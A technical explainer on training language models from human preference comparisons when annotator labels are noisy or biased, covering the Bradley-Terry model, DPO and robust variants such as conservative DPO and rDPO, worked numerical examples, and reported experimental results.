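# Learning from human preferences when annotators are noisy or biased

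## How models learn from comparisons, and how labels go wrong

Learning from human preferences trains AI systems on comparisons. People choose the better of two outputs, and a training procedure adjusts the system to produce more of what they chose. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, rely on it for qualities that are hard to write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or tact. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The comparisons are an imperfect record of what people want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists instructions, culture, expertise, fatigue and interface design among the things that change people's answers. The harm done by the resulting errors depends heavily on their form, and "noise" covers several forms that affect training quite differently.

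### From two outputs to a trained model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure that starts with a language model that has had some prior training on good answers. The model generates two outputs for a prompt, and an annotator picks one. The prompt, the two outputs and the label make up a preference pair. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to score chosen outputs above rejected ones. In the last stage, the language model, now called the policy, generates new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A penalty with weight β keeps the policy close to its starting point, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Developers can also skip this last stage and use best-of-N, which generates N outputs from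 the unchanged policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which also serves to rank sports teams from match results. For outputs A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B), it sets

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

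Only the difference between the two rewards, the reward gap, enters the formula. A gap of zero gives an even split, and a wide gap gives near certainty. Read backwards, the gap is the logarithm of the odds: if annotators choose A over B three times out of four, the gap is log 3, or about 1.1. Adding ten points to every output for a prompt would change nothing, so the labels can fix rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable, which means minimising the average over all pairs of

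loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses the same loss without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues begin with a known result about the last stage of RLHF. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives to output y. The policy that best trades reward against the penalty is then

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing Z would mean summing over every possible output, which is far too expensive. But the equation also gives the reward in terms of the policy:

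r(y) = β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z.

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and in the difference Z cancels. Putting what remains into the loss gives

loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)]).

Developers can minimise the DPO loss directly on the policy, without reinforcement learning. A wrong label therefore has the same kind of effect in both methods. In RLHF it distorts the gap between the two outputs' scores, and in DPO it distorts how far the policy shifts probability from one output to the other.

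### Four things that go by the name of noise

Some of what looks like annotator error is already part of the Bradley-Terry model. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out the model's assumptions about annotators. Each output has a fixed true reward. Each annotator compares their own imperfect estimates of the two rewards, and the difference between their two errors follows a logistic distribution centred on zero. If annotators are picked at random, these assumptions give the formula above, so the model predicts split votes on close pairs. At a reward gap of 1, about 27% of labels favour the worse output even if no one misclicks. These labels are useful because their share distinguishes a gap of 1 from a gap of 3. If every annotator always chose the better output, the data would show how the outputs rank but not how far apart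 their rewards are.

Random noise comes on top of this. In the version that Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, analyse, something reverses each label with the same probability ε, the flip rate, whatever the pair. A slip of the mouse is the natural picture. If p is the Bradley-Terry probability of choosing A, the probability that the record shows A is

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

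Assuming the same flip rate for every pair is convenient but not very believable. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, keep the formula but give each pair its own ε, which they estimate from the lengths of the two outputs, how predictable the text is to the model, and the model's own reward gap. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, write the flip rate as a function of the pair, with random noise as the special case where the function is constant. In one of their versions, flips occur only in the pairs with the smallest gaps. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume in the theory of *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that the rate does not depend on the pair, but even they concede that annotators are more likely to mislabel similar responses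 than distinct ones.

Pair-dependent noise is hard to tell from ordinary randomness by looking at labels. A pair that splits 52 to 48 may have a tiny gap between its two responses, or a wider gap and a high flip rate, so published noise estimates need to be read with care. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the roughly 320,000 labels in HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons, are noisy. That would be a very high flip rate, but some of the flagged labels may be minority votes on close pairs.

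Systematic bias means that errors lean the same way across many labels. In the terms of Sun and colleagues, the annotators' misjudgments no longer centre on zero. The standard example is a bias towards longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer answers are over-represented among the chosen outputs in preference datasets, and that annotators favour answers that flatter the user's existing beliefs.

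Chatbot Arena is a public site where users vote between the answers of two chatbots. In *Does style matter?* (2024), its operator, LMSYS, fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, with added terms for length and formatting. The coefficient for length was 0.249, while the largest for formatting was only 0.031. Between two equally strong chatbots with the same formatting, an answer one unit longer on the normalised scale would get about 56% of the votes. Controlling for length alone moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 15th. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) refitted the model and found a length coefficient of 0.238. Both analyses are observational, and as LMSYS noted, a longer answer may also be a better one, so part of the coefficient could reflect better answers rather than a bias towards length.

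None of the four covers the case in which two users simply want different things and neither label is a mistake.

### Two pairs, worked through

The table compares two pairs of outputs, one with a true reward gap of 1 and the other with a true gap of 3. For each pair, it gives the share of labels that favor the better output and the gap a learner would infer from that share with unlimited data.

| Labels | Share at gap 1 | Inferred gap | Share at gap 3 | Inferred gap |
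|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, no errors | 0.731 | 1.00 | 0.953 | 3.00 |
| Random flips, 20% everywhere | 0.639 | 0.57 | 0.772 | 1.22 |
| Pair-dependent flips, 45% on the close pair and 5% on the other | 0.523 | 0.09 | 0.907 | 2.28 |
| Bonus of 1.5 for the worse output, which is longer | 0.378 | −0.50 | 0.818 | 1.50 |

Randomly flipping 20% of the labels preserves the order of the outputs, as would any flip rate below one half, but it shrinks the gaps between their scores. This happens because the loss pulls hardest on pairs where the model's ranking contradicts the label. At a gap of 3, a label for the worse output pulls about twenty times as hard as a label for the better one, so even a modest share of wrong labels draws the scores together until the two pulls balance. Larger gaps shrink proportionally more, with the gap of 1 keeping 57% of its size and the gap of 3 keeping 41%.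 No learned gap can exceed 1.39, because with one label in five reversed, even a perfect answer wins only 80% of the time.

Random label flips can be detected, at least in principle. Suppose three outputs have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, the comparisons imply gaps of 0.57 and 0.99 between neighbouring outputs, which add up to 1.56, but a gap of 1.22 between the worst and the best. No set of three scores can produce all three gaps.

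At the rates in the table, pair-dependent flips affect the close pair most, leaving it nearly indistinguishable from a tie. The wide pair loses only about a quarter of its gap. If the flip rate on the close pair rose above one half, the pair's order would reverse.

The length bonus behaves differently from the cases above. Suppose annotators judge as before but add 1.5 to the reward of any long output, and in both pairs the worse output is the long one. On the close pair the inferred gap becomes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the learner prefers the worse output. The order reverses whenever the bonus exceeds the true gap, so the wide pair, with a gap of 3, keeps its order. Collecting more labels makes the error more certain. With 100 labels on such close pairs, the majority would already favour the worse output about 99 times in 100. The model's fit doesn't reveal the bias either, because the labels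 fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, with a reward equal to the true one plus a bonus for length.

### What "robust" can mean

Calling a method robust to such errors can mean that it recovers the reward, recovers the ranking, or trains a policy that performs well.

Recovering the reward, up to a constant for each prompt, means getting the reward gaps between responses right. Nishimori and colleagues point out that the ordinary logistic loss can do this when the labels are clean and the Bradley-Terry model holds. When 20% of the labels are flipped, the learned gaps are too small, as the table shows, but a corrected loss can fix this if developers know the flip rate.

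Recovering only the ranking of outputs is easier than recovering their exact rewards. Sun and colleagues argue that the ranking is often enough, since a reward model that orders outputs correctly will pick out the best one even if the gaps between its scores are wrong. Best-of-N uses only the ranking. For trained policies, Nishimori and colleagues proved that if a reward orders every pair of outputs correctly, the best policy under that reward and the usual penalty has a higher true reward than the starting model, but the proof does not establish how much higher.

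Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, showed that when a reward model misorders few pairs, best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves an optimal win rate. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which its output beats one from the starting model. A low error rate does not bound the loss in expected reward, because it counts a swap between two nearly equal answers the same as a swap between a good answer and a disastrous one.

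The usual measure of how well a reward model ranks responses is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that the model orders as the labels do. Another weakness of this measure is that it can favor a model that has learned the annotators' bias when the held-out labels carry the same bias as the training labels. On the close pair with the length bonus, a reward model that had learned the true order would agree with 38% of labels, and one that had learned the bias would agree with 62%.

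The last meaning concerns the trained policy. Chowdhury and colleagues measure the difference in true expected reward between it and the best policy. The sizes of the reward gaps matter here. With β set to 1, a true gap of 3 should multiply the odds of the better output by about 20, but the shrunken gap of 1.22 multiplies them by only 3.4. The policy therefore stays closer to its starting point, much as it would under a heavier penalty. Lowering β would compensate for some of this, but no single β suits both pairs, because their gaps shrank by different proportions.

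A reward model can rank outputs perfectly and still make reinforcement learning slow. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that this happens when the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the outputs that a policy is likely to produce. A less accurate reward model that spreads its scores further apart can train a better policy in the same time.

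Not every scoring error harms the trained model. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified policy and found that errors on outputs the policy hardly ever produces have a negligible effect. Scoring a mediocre output too low can even speed up training, because the policy might otherwise settle on that output and stall. They also built versions of ranking accuracy that weight each mistake by its likely harm. These usually tracked the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak. The quality of the policy therefore depends on where it starts and how it learns, as well as on the quality of the labels.

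Researchers draw four different conclusions about label errors. Some think the training loss can correct for them if developers know roughly how often and where they occur. Others think ordinary noise does little harm because it mostly preserves the order of outputs and averages out with more labels. Others attribute the damage to systematic bias, which remains however many labels are collected. Some also doubt that annotators share a single preference that any method could recover.

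## The view that the training loss can correct label errors

If chance reverses a fixed share of labels, developers can undo the damage without finding a single wrong one. Suppose 64% of the recorded labels for a pair favour output A, and random flips have reversed 20% of all labels. Write p for the share that would have favoured A without the flips. Then

0.64 = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p),

so p is 0.73, the share that goes with a reward gap of 1. The calculation uses the flip rate and nothing about individual labels.

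There are also practical reasons to correct label errors in the training loss. Checking labels by hand is slow, and the checkers make mistakes too. A corrected loss needs no new annotators and hardly any extra computing. Chowdhury and colleagues show that one recipe covers DPO, reward models and several other losses, and they calculate how many extra labels make up for a given rate of flipped labels. The correction is also easy to test, since an experimenter can flip labels on purpose and see whether the corrected loss recovers the result from clean labels.

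### Two corrections with opposite signs

Let h be the gap that the model currently assigns between the recorded winner and the recorded loser of a pair. The ordinary loss is L = −log σ(h), and the loss with the pair reversed is L′ = −log σ(−h). The difference L′ − L always equals h.

With a flip rate of ε, the model gives the recorded label a probability of (1 − ε)σ(h) + εσ(−h), and maximum likelihood would minimise −log of that mixture. Conservative DPO minimises something simpler:

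(1 − ε)L + εL′.

Because the logarithm is concave, the log of an average is at least the average of the logs (Jensen's inequality), so the simpler loss is an upper bound on the exact one. Eric Mitchell, a co-author of DPO, named the method in a 2023 note. The method amounts to label smoothing, an older technique for training classifiers that changes the recorded winner's target from 1 to 1 − ε.

Smoothing in effect adds a second round of flips to the ones already in the data. When the flip rate and the smoothing rate are both ε, the wrong order gets an average weight of 2ε(1 − ε), so conservative DPO on data with 20% flips behaves like plain DPO on data with 32%. The flips alone shrink true gaps of 1 and 3 to 0.57 and 1.22, and conservative DPO shrinks them further, to 0.34 and 0.68. The benefit of conservative DPO is that it limits how far the model can go in fitting any one label.

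Cancelling the flips takes a loss that averages out to L, the loss on the true label. Try a combination aL + bL′. The weight on L has to average to one and the weight on L′ to zero, which means

(1 − ε)a + εb = 1 and εa + (1 − ε)b = 0.

Solving for a and b gives robust DPO, or rDPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues reached by a different route, through the log-odds of the two labels:

rDPO loss = ((1 − ε)L − εL′) / (1 − 2ε).

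Their proof that this works is short. Let L now be the loss on the true order and L′ the loss on the reverse.

1. With probability 1 − ε the record is right, and the loss is ((1 − ε)L − εL′) / (1 − 2ε).
2. With probability ε the record is reversed, L and L′ change places, and the loss is ((1 − ε)L′ − εL) / (1 − 2ε).
3. The average is [(1 − ε)²L − ε(1 − ε)L′ + ε(1 − ε)L′ − ε²L] / (1 − 2ε).
4. The two L′ terms cancel, which leaves [(1 − ε)² − ε²]L / (1 − 2ε).
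5. Since (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, the average is L.

For example, with ε = 0.2 and a fitted gap of 1, L is 0.313 and L′ is 1.313. The corrected loss is then −0.020 for a correct label and 1.647 for a flipped one. With 80% of labels correct and 20% flipped, these average to 0.313, which equals L. The proof holds regardless of why the annotator chose as they did, so the correction removes the average effect of the flips but keeps the information in honest disagreements over close pairs.

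Because L′ − L = h, each loss is the ordinary one plus a multiple of the gap. Conservative DPO is L + εh, and rDPO is L − εh/(1 − 2ε). Conservative DPO penalises wide gaps, and rDPO rewards them. The strength with which each loss pushes the recorded winner up is

- DPO: σ(−h)
- conservative DPO: σ(−h) − ε
- rDPO: σ(−h) + ε/(1 − 2ε).

rDPO pushes the model toward the labeled preference harder than DPO does on every pair, including those with flipped labels. It relies on correct labels outnumbering flipped ones and doesn't correct the label on any particular pair.

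### The guarantee and its price

A loss that is right on average does not by itself give a good policy from a finite dataset. Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound for log-linear policies, in which the score of an output is a weighted sum of d fixed features. This is roughly what happens if developers train only the last layer of a language model. With n labels, the trained policy's expected true reward falls short of the best policy's by an amount of order

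√(d/n) / (1 − 2ε).

Clean labels give the same expression with ε = 0. To reach the same bound with flips, n has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is about 1.6 at ε = 0.1, 2.8 at 0.2 and 25 at 0.4.

The square reflects a real loss of information. On a close pair, flips multiply the lean away from 50–50 by 1 − 2ε, and detecting a lean half as large takes four times as many labels. Wide gaps require even more labels than the formula suggests. At ε = 0.2, a standard calculation based on the Fisher information in each label shows that the number needed rises by a factor of about 3.3 for a pair with a gap of 1 and about 11 for a gap of 3. On the wide pair, a clean vote for the worse output is rare and therefore informative, but flips make it hard to distinguish from an error. Still, at moderate flip rates, many projects could collect the extra labels.

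The phrase "of order" leaves out several conditions, though. One is coverage, which means that the starting model's outputs must vary in every feature that matters, because labels can't teach the policy about a feature that never varies in the data. The bound contains a constant that depends on coverage and becomes infinite when coverage fails.

The proof also needs a limit on the size of the parameters and scores, and the bound depends heavily on that limit. If β times the largest allowed score is 1, the relevant constant is about 57, and if it is 2, the constant is about 3,000. The theorem is therefore much more useful for understanding how the error scales with n and ε than for estimating how many labels a project needs.

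For neural policies, including any language model trained in full, the bound has an additional term that depends on how curved the network's scores are as a function of its parameters. This term grows with the flip rate and, as Chowdhury and colleagues say, does not shrink as labels accumulate. The theorem therefore does not establish that such a language model approaches the best policy, even with unlimited labels and a known ε.

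### What the experiments tested

Chowdhury and colleagues' first experiment comes close to the theory's conditions. GPT-2 Large had to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone, given the first 20 tokens of each. A sentiment classifier supplied the gold reward. The researchers kept only pairs whose gold rewards differed by more than 0.1, flipped each label with probability 0.4, and trained on 10,000 pairs.

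After 1,000 steps, the mean gold reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for conservative DPO. DPO trained on clean labels also reached 0.99, so the correction recovered all the reward lost to flipped labels. With a separate reward model and reinforcement learning (RLHF), the corrected loss gave 0.94, the ordinary loss 0.78 and the conservative loss 0.87, so conservative smoothing improved on the ordinary loss in this setting, although it had lowered the reward in DPO.

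The result is strong, but the conditions were favourable. The training loss used the exact flip rate, and the gold reward always determined the winner, with no split votes on close pairs. A model that ranks each pair correctly but exaggerates every reward gap would score just as well here.

The other experiment used Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogues (HH-RLHF) and compared each trained model with the starting model on win rate against the dataset's chosen answers. With Llama-2-7b, rDPO improved the win rate by 51.2%, DPO by 45.8% and conservative DPO by 39.2%. With GPT-2 Large, the improvements were 24.3%, 22.2% and 18.3%.

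The paper's introduction suggests that the researchers added noise to both datasets, but in describing the dialogue experiment they mention no flips and call the true noise level unknown. They tried four values of ε, kept 0.1 because it gave the best accuracy on part of the test set, and used the same value for conservative DPO. The experiment therefore shows that rDPO, tuned for natural data, beat plain DPO by a few points, but not that it removed a known amount of noise. The choice of 0.1 is also not a measurement of how many labels are wrong.

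Later work has repeated the comparison with newer models. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) trained Llama-2-7B on Reddit summaries and on the Anthropic dialogues, with 20%, 30% or 40% of labels flipped, and gave each correction method the true flip rate. GPT-5.1 judged the answers against those of plain DPO. On summaries with 40% of labels flipped, rDPO's win rate was 41 percentage points higher than its loss rate, while conservative DPO's win rate was 15 points lower than its loss rate. The same ordering held at every flip rate on both tasks.

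Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, tuned every method separately and had GPT-5 compare the resulting answers with the starting model's. The table gives the methods' win rates for Llama-3.2-3B, in per cent. IPO is a variant of DPO with a squared-error loss that does not include a flip rate.

| Method | Dialogue, no added flips | Dialogue, 40% added | Summaries, no added flips | Summaries, 40% added |
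|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 56.1 |
| Conservative DPO | 85.3 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 57.0 |
| IPO | 85.6 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 69.3 |
| rDPO | 88.0 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 77.3 |

When 40% of the labels are flipped, rDPO gains 15 to 21 points over DPO, which is hard to explain except by the correction. On summaries without added flips, rDPO gains 14 points, but IPO gains just as much without modeling noise. Part of rDPO's advantage on ordinary data may therefore come from training the model differently from DPO, regardless of label errors.

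The correction helped reward models much less. Wang and colleagues tested them with best-of-20, and for Llama-3.2-3B the average win rate was 75.7% with the rDPO-style loss and 75.5% without it. Random flips on average preserve the ranking that best-of-N relies on, so there was little to correct. The loss did help the smaller Qwen-3-1.7B on the dialogues when 40% of labels were flipped, raising its win rate from 43.9% to 52.1%.

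### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

Outside an experiment, no one hands developers the value of ε. Suppose the true flip rate is ε but the loss uses a guess, e. Repeating the proof with both numbers gives an average loss of

[(1 − e − ε)L + (ε − e)L′] / (1 − 2e).

The two weights still add up to one, so the result is the ordinary loss with a leftover flip rate of

ρ = (ε − e) / (1 − 2e).

If the guessed flip rate is too low, some of the flips remain uncorrected. Guessing too high makes ρ negative, and the fitted gaps are then larger than the true ones. The table shows the fitted gaps with unlimited data when the true flip rate is 0.2.

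| Assumed rate | Leftover rate ρ | Fitted gap when the true gap is 1 | Fitted gap when the true gap is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.20 | 0.57 | 1.22 |
| 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.72 | 1.65 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.25 | −0.10 | 1.25 | no limit |
| 0.30 | −0.25 | 1.71 | no limit |

Guessing too high an error rate does more harm than guessing too low. An assumed rate of 0.1 is off by half but still moves both fitted gaps toward their true values. An assumed rate of 0.25 is off by five points, yet the wide pair no longer has a finite solution, and its fitted gap grows for as long as training continues. This happens to every pair whose true gap exceeds log[(1 − e − ε)/(e − ε)], which is 2.4 for a guess of 0.25 and 1.6 for a guess of 0.3. Developers who have to guess should therefore guess low. The order of the outputs is preserved in every row, so a wrong guess affects trained policies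 but not best-of-N.

Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning ε on held-out data. This is sound in principle if labels are flipped at random. A model with true pairwise accuracy A has an accuracy of ε + (1 − 2ε)A on noisy labels, so the model that looks best on noisy labels is also the best on clean ones. But noise shrinks the differences between models. At ε = 0.4, a true advantage of five points becomes one point, which takes a large held-out set to detect.

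The assumption of a constant flip rate is the less realistic one in practice. When the rate varies from pair to pair, the formula for ρ applies to each pair separately. In the earlier example of pair-dependent noise, the close pair had a flip rate of 45% and the wide pair 5%. A developer who knew the average rate, 25%, and used it for both pairs would be left with ρ = 0.4 on the close pair and −0.4 on the wide one. The estimated gap would be 0.19 for the close pair, whose true gap is 1, and would grow without limit for the wide pair. Plain DPO gave 0.09 and 2.28, so correcting with the average rate barely improves the estimate for the close pair, where most of the errors are, and makes the estimate for the wide pair worse.

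Systematic bias is worse still. In the earlier example, the bonus for length turned a true gap of 1 into −0.5. An rDPO loss with ε = 0.2 would correct those labels as if random flips had weakened a stronger preference, moving the estimate to −0.87, even further from the true gap. Some guarantees don't use a flip rate and rest on other assumptions, such as a small number of outlying labels or a contaminated share of the data.

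### A loss with no lower limit

Even with the right ε, the rDPO loss has no lower limit on an individual pair, because as h grows, L approaches zero while −εh/(1 − 2ε) keeps falling. DPO's push to increase h fades once the model agrees with a label, but rDPO's push never drops below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 at ε = 0.1 and 2 at ε = 0.4. At ε = 0.4 the push ranges only from 2 to 3, so the loss widens every recorded gap at nearly the same rate, whether or not the model already agrees with the label.

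With unlimited data this does no harm, because each pair would carry many labels, some of them contradictory, and the average loss would have its minimum at the true gap. But real datasets usually hold one label per pair. If a model can scale up all its fitted gaps together, its total rDPO loss falls without limit when the gaps contradict less than a share ε of the recorded labels, weighting each label by the size of its gap. A large language model that memorises its training data, including the flipped labels, easily meets that condition.

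The theorem rules this out by limiting the parameters. In practice, short training has the same effect. The IMDb run made about 1.6 passes through its data, and Qu and colleagues made one. These experiments don't show how rDPO behaves over long training on natural labels.

Conservative DPO has the opposite habit. Its push reaches zero when σ(−h) = ε, that is, at

h = log((1 − ε)/ε),

and beyond that point it pulls the gap back. The stopping point is 2.2 at ε = 0.1, 1.4 at 0.2 and 0.4 at 0.4. This protects the model from memorising wrong labels, but it sets the same ceiling for a close pair and a wide one. At high flip rates the ceiling is so low that the policy hardly learns anything, which fits the poor showing of conservative DPO in most of the comparisons above.

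### The corrections of 2026

Wang and colleagues solve the problem of the missing lower limit by going back to the exact likelihood. Their loss for DPO equals, up to a constant,

−log[(1 − ε)σ(h) + εσ(−h)].

The conservative DPO loss is only an upper bound on this expression. Chowdhury and colleagues had set the expression aside because its average differs from the clean loss. The values do differ, but with the right ε the average still has its minimum at the true gap, and training depends on the location of the minimum.

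When the model strongly contradicts a label, rDPO's gradient is at its largest, and the method relies on other labels to cancel the error if the label is wrong. The likelihood loss instead treats the label as probably flipped, so its gradient shrinks toward zero. At ε = 0.2, this gradient peaks at a third of DPO's maximum, for pairs that the model gets slightly wrong, and it also shrinks toward zero as the model agrees more strongly with the label. The risk is that if the model starts out confidently wrong, correct labels that contradict it will also have little effect.

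In Wang and colleagues' tests, the new loss averaged 85.9% with Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 84.7% for rDPO, and 79.4% with Qwen-3-1.7B, compared with 74.5%. In training reward models, it beat the ordinary loss by about four points with Llama-3.2-3B and six with Qwen-3-1.7B, while the rDPO-style loss gained two points or less.

They also prove that overestimating the flip rate does no harm, which would remove the main practical obstacle. The proof assumes that all annotators would choose the same output if no labels were flipped. The ideal gap is then infinite, so training cannot overshoot it. The averaged rDPO loss has the same infinite optimum under this assumption, although its value has no lower limit. With Bradley-Terry votes, the likelihood loss and rDPO share their optimum for any assumed rate, so the table of misestimated rates applies to both. Assuming a rate of 0.3 when the true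 rate is 0.2 still turns a gap of 1 into 1.71. Overestimates may be tolerable in practice, since a rescaled version of the loss did best at high settings on the dialogue data. But the result only guarantees that the model learns which output is preferred, not how strongly.

Qu and colleagues drop the global flip rate and learn a weight for each pair. If q is the share of recorded labels that favour A, weighting labels for A by w₁ and labels for B by w₂ moves the fitted gap to

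log[q/(1 − q)] + log(w₁/w₂).

The right ratio of weights can therefore restore the clean gap under any pattern of errors, even a systematic bias. Qu and colleagues prove that training can find this ratio if it has clean labels as targets and the weights are flexible enough to fit every pair. They present this as an ideal case, since a developer with enough clean labels would hardly need the noisy ones.

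The practical method replaces the clean labels with a consistency check. A small network learns to set the weights so that the policy keeps its preference when a prompt is machine-translated into Chinese and back. When both methods were compared with plain DPO, this one did better than rDPO at almost every setting.

On summaries with 20% of labels flipped, the method gave untouched pairs an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33, which cut the effective share of flips to about 10%. On dialogues with 40% flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, and the effective share was still about 39%. The method could therefore barely distinguish flipped labels from untouched ones in the noisier data, where doing so would be most useful. The consistency check also cannot detect a learned preference for long answers, because the policy will still favour them after the prompt is translated.

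*PLC-DPO* (posterior label correction; Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) goes further and lets training reverse labels. For each pair, the method compares the gap that the policy currently assigns with a running average over recent pairs. A high value counts as evidence that the label is right, a low value that it is flipped, and a value near the average that the pair is a tie. The method uses this evidence to weight the three parts of its loss, which are the ordinary loss, the reversed loss, and a penalty on any large gap. Pairs with unclear evidence stay close to the ordinary loss. Training begins with plain DPO so that the policy can learn some preferences before the correction starts.

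With a reward model as judge, PLC-DPO won 60.5% of comparisons with plain DPO across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. RE-PO, another method that estimates label reliability, averaged 49.2%. The runner-up, at 55.5%, is called rDPO, but the paper attributes it to work on controlling answer length, so it may not be the loss discussed here. PLC-DPO matched DPO on two fairly clean datasets and won about 70% of comparisons when 30% of the labels were flipped. Reversing labels mattered much more than detecting ties. Removing the option to reverse labels lowered the average on four benchmarks from 59.0% to 51.6%, while removing the tie option lowered it by less than two points. The largest drop, to 48.9%, came from removing the initial phase of plain DPO and the caution on unclear pairs.

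No theorem supports the procedure, and Cho and colleagues name routing errors as a subject for future theory. In their diagnostics with 20% random flips, the method gave a flipped pair a higher flip score than an untouched one 73% of the time. When the flips fell on hard pairs, it did so 29% of the time at a flip rate of 5%, 37% at 10% and 49% at 20%, all below the 50% expected from guessing. At the 5% rate, it also judged "flipped" the most likely state for 26% of all pairs. Some of those may be genuine mistakes in the original data, since an independent reward model disagreed with 23% of the labels in a clean sample. But the method counts any below-average gap as evidence of a flip, even when the policy agrees with the label. Cho and colleagues also acknowledge that this evidence, which comes from the policy itself, can mislead when the policy and its starting model share a systematic error.

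## The view that ordinary noise does little harm

Every correction for label noise relies on an estimate of how many labels are wrong, or which ones, and a bad estimate can produce a worse model than training without correction. Developers can also keep the standard loss, and several experiments suggest that this usually does little harm, because a large set of comparisons yields much the same ranking of outputs when a fifth of its labels are wrong.

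The view that ordinary noise does little harm applies only to average performance on benchmarks and to roughly random errors. Because benchmarks count every misordered pair equally, a model can score well and still make serious mistakes on rare prompts. People who hold this view can agree that a bias shared by all annotators does damage. Nearly all the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers added the errors themselves, often to labels that already contained an unknown number of mistakes.

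### Three kinds of simulated error

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how much a given amount of labelling error reduces performance in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. The three Google researchers used two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in Anthropic's dialogues. For each task, they trained T5-XXL, a language model with 11 billion parameters, on human comparisons and treated its scores as the gold reward. The policy was T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters. It wrote eight outputs for each prompt, and the researchers grouped these at random into four pairs. A simulated annotator labelled the pairs, and the researchers then trained the policy on those labels with plain DPO.

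The annotator made one of three kinds of error:

- Random errors reversed each label with a fixed probability.
- Stochastic errors followed the Bradley-Terry model. The annotator chose the better output with probability σ(gap/γ), so most errors fell on close pairs, and a higher γ produced more of them.
- Gaussian errors came from adding normally distributed noise to each output's gold reward and picking the higher total, much as an inaccurate reward model would.

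Gao and colleagues tuned each kind of noise to produce error rates from 5% to 50%. They counted how often the trained policy's output had a higher gold reward than the starting model's.

Below an error rate of 30%, ten more percentage points of error lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. With 45% of the labels wrong, the trained policy beat the starting model more than half the time on both tasks. Training made the model worse only at 50%, where the labels carry no information. The three kinds of error did similar harm at equal rates.

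Gao and colleagues call performance "highly sensitive" to noise, and they also conclude from the same results that training on very noisy labels is worthwhile. Which of these matters more depends on where real labels fall on the curve. In the published figures they collected, crowd workers' error rates range from 19%, on the gentle part of the curve, to 37%, close to the steep part.

Some of that error may be ordinary disagreement over close pairs. When γ is 1, stochastic errors are the split votes that the Bradley-Terry model predicts from the gold reward. By interpolation between the study's settings, an annotator with γ = 1 would contradict the gold reward on about 21% of the summary pairs and 29% of the dialogue pairs. These pairs would therefore produce an error rate of roughly 20% to 30% even if annotators made no careless mistakes.

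The researchers also tried some simple remedies. Neither a heavier penalty for departing from the starting model nor more dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, helped. Discarding close pairs did help with stochastic and Gaussian errors, even when it removed more than half the data. It didn't help with random errors, which are as common on wide pairs as on close ones. The filter also relied on the gold reward, which developers don't have. The experiments used DPO and T5 models and tested one kind of error at a time, so the curve may steepen at a different point in other systems.

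### Flipped labels in public datasets

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, used existing datasets instead of a simulated annotator. They flipped random shares of the labels in four datasets: HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena votes, UltraFeedback (whose responses and rankings are both machine-generated) and SafeRLHF (comparisons about safety). They then trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Pairwise accuracy fell little until 30 to 40% of the labels were flipped. The table shows the percentage of its peak accuracy that each model kept with 30% of the labels flipped.

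| Dataset | OPT-350M | TinyLlama-1B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6 | 90.1 | 78.9 | 92.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0 | 95.4 | 93.3 | 93.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 94.9 | 95.4 | 94.6 | 92.4 |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6 | 94.4 | 84.9 | 90.7 |

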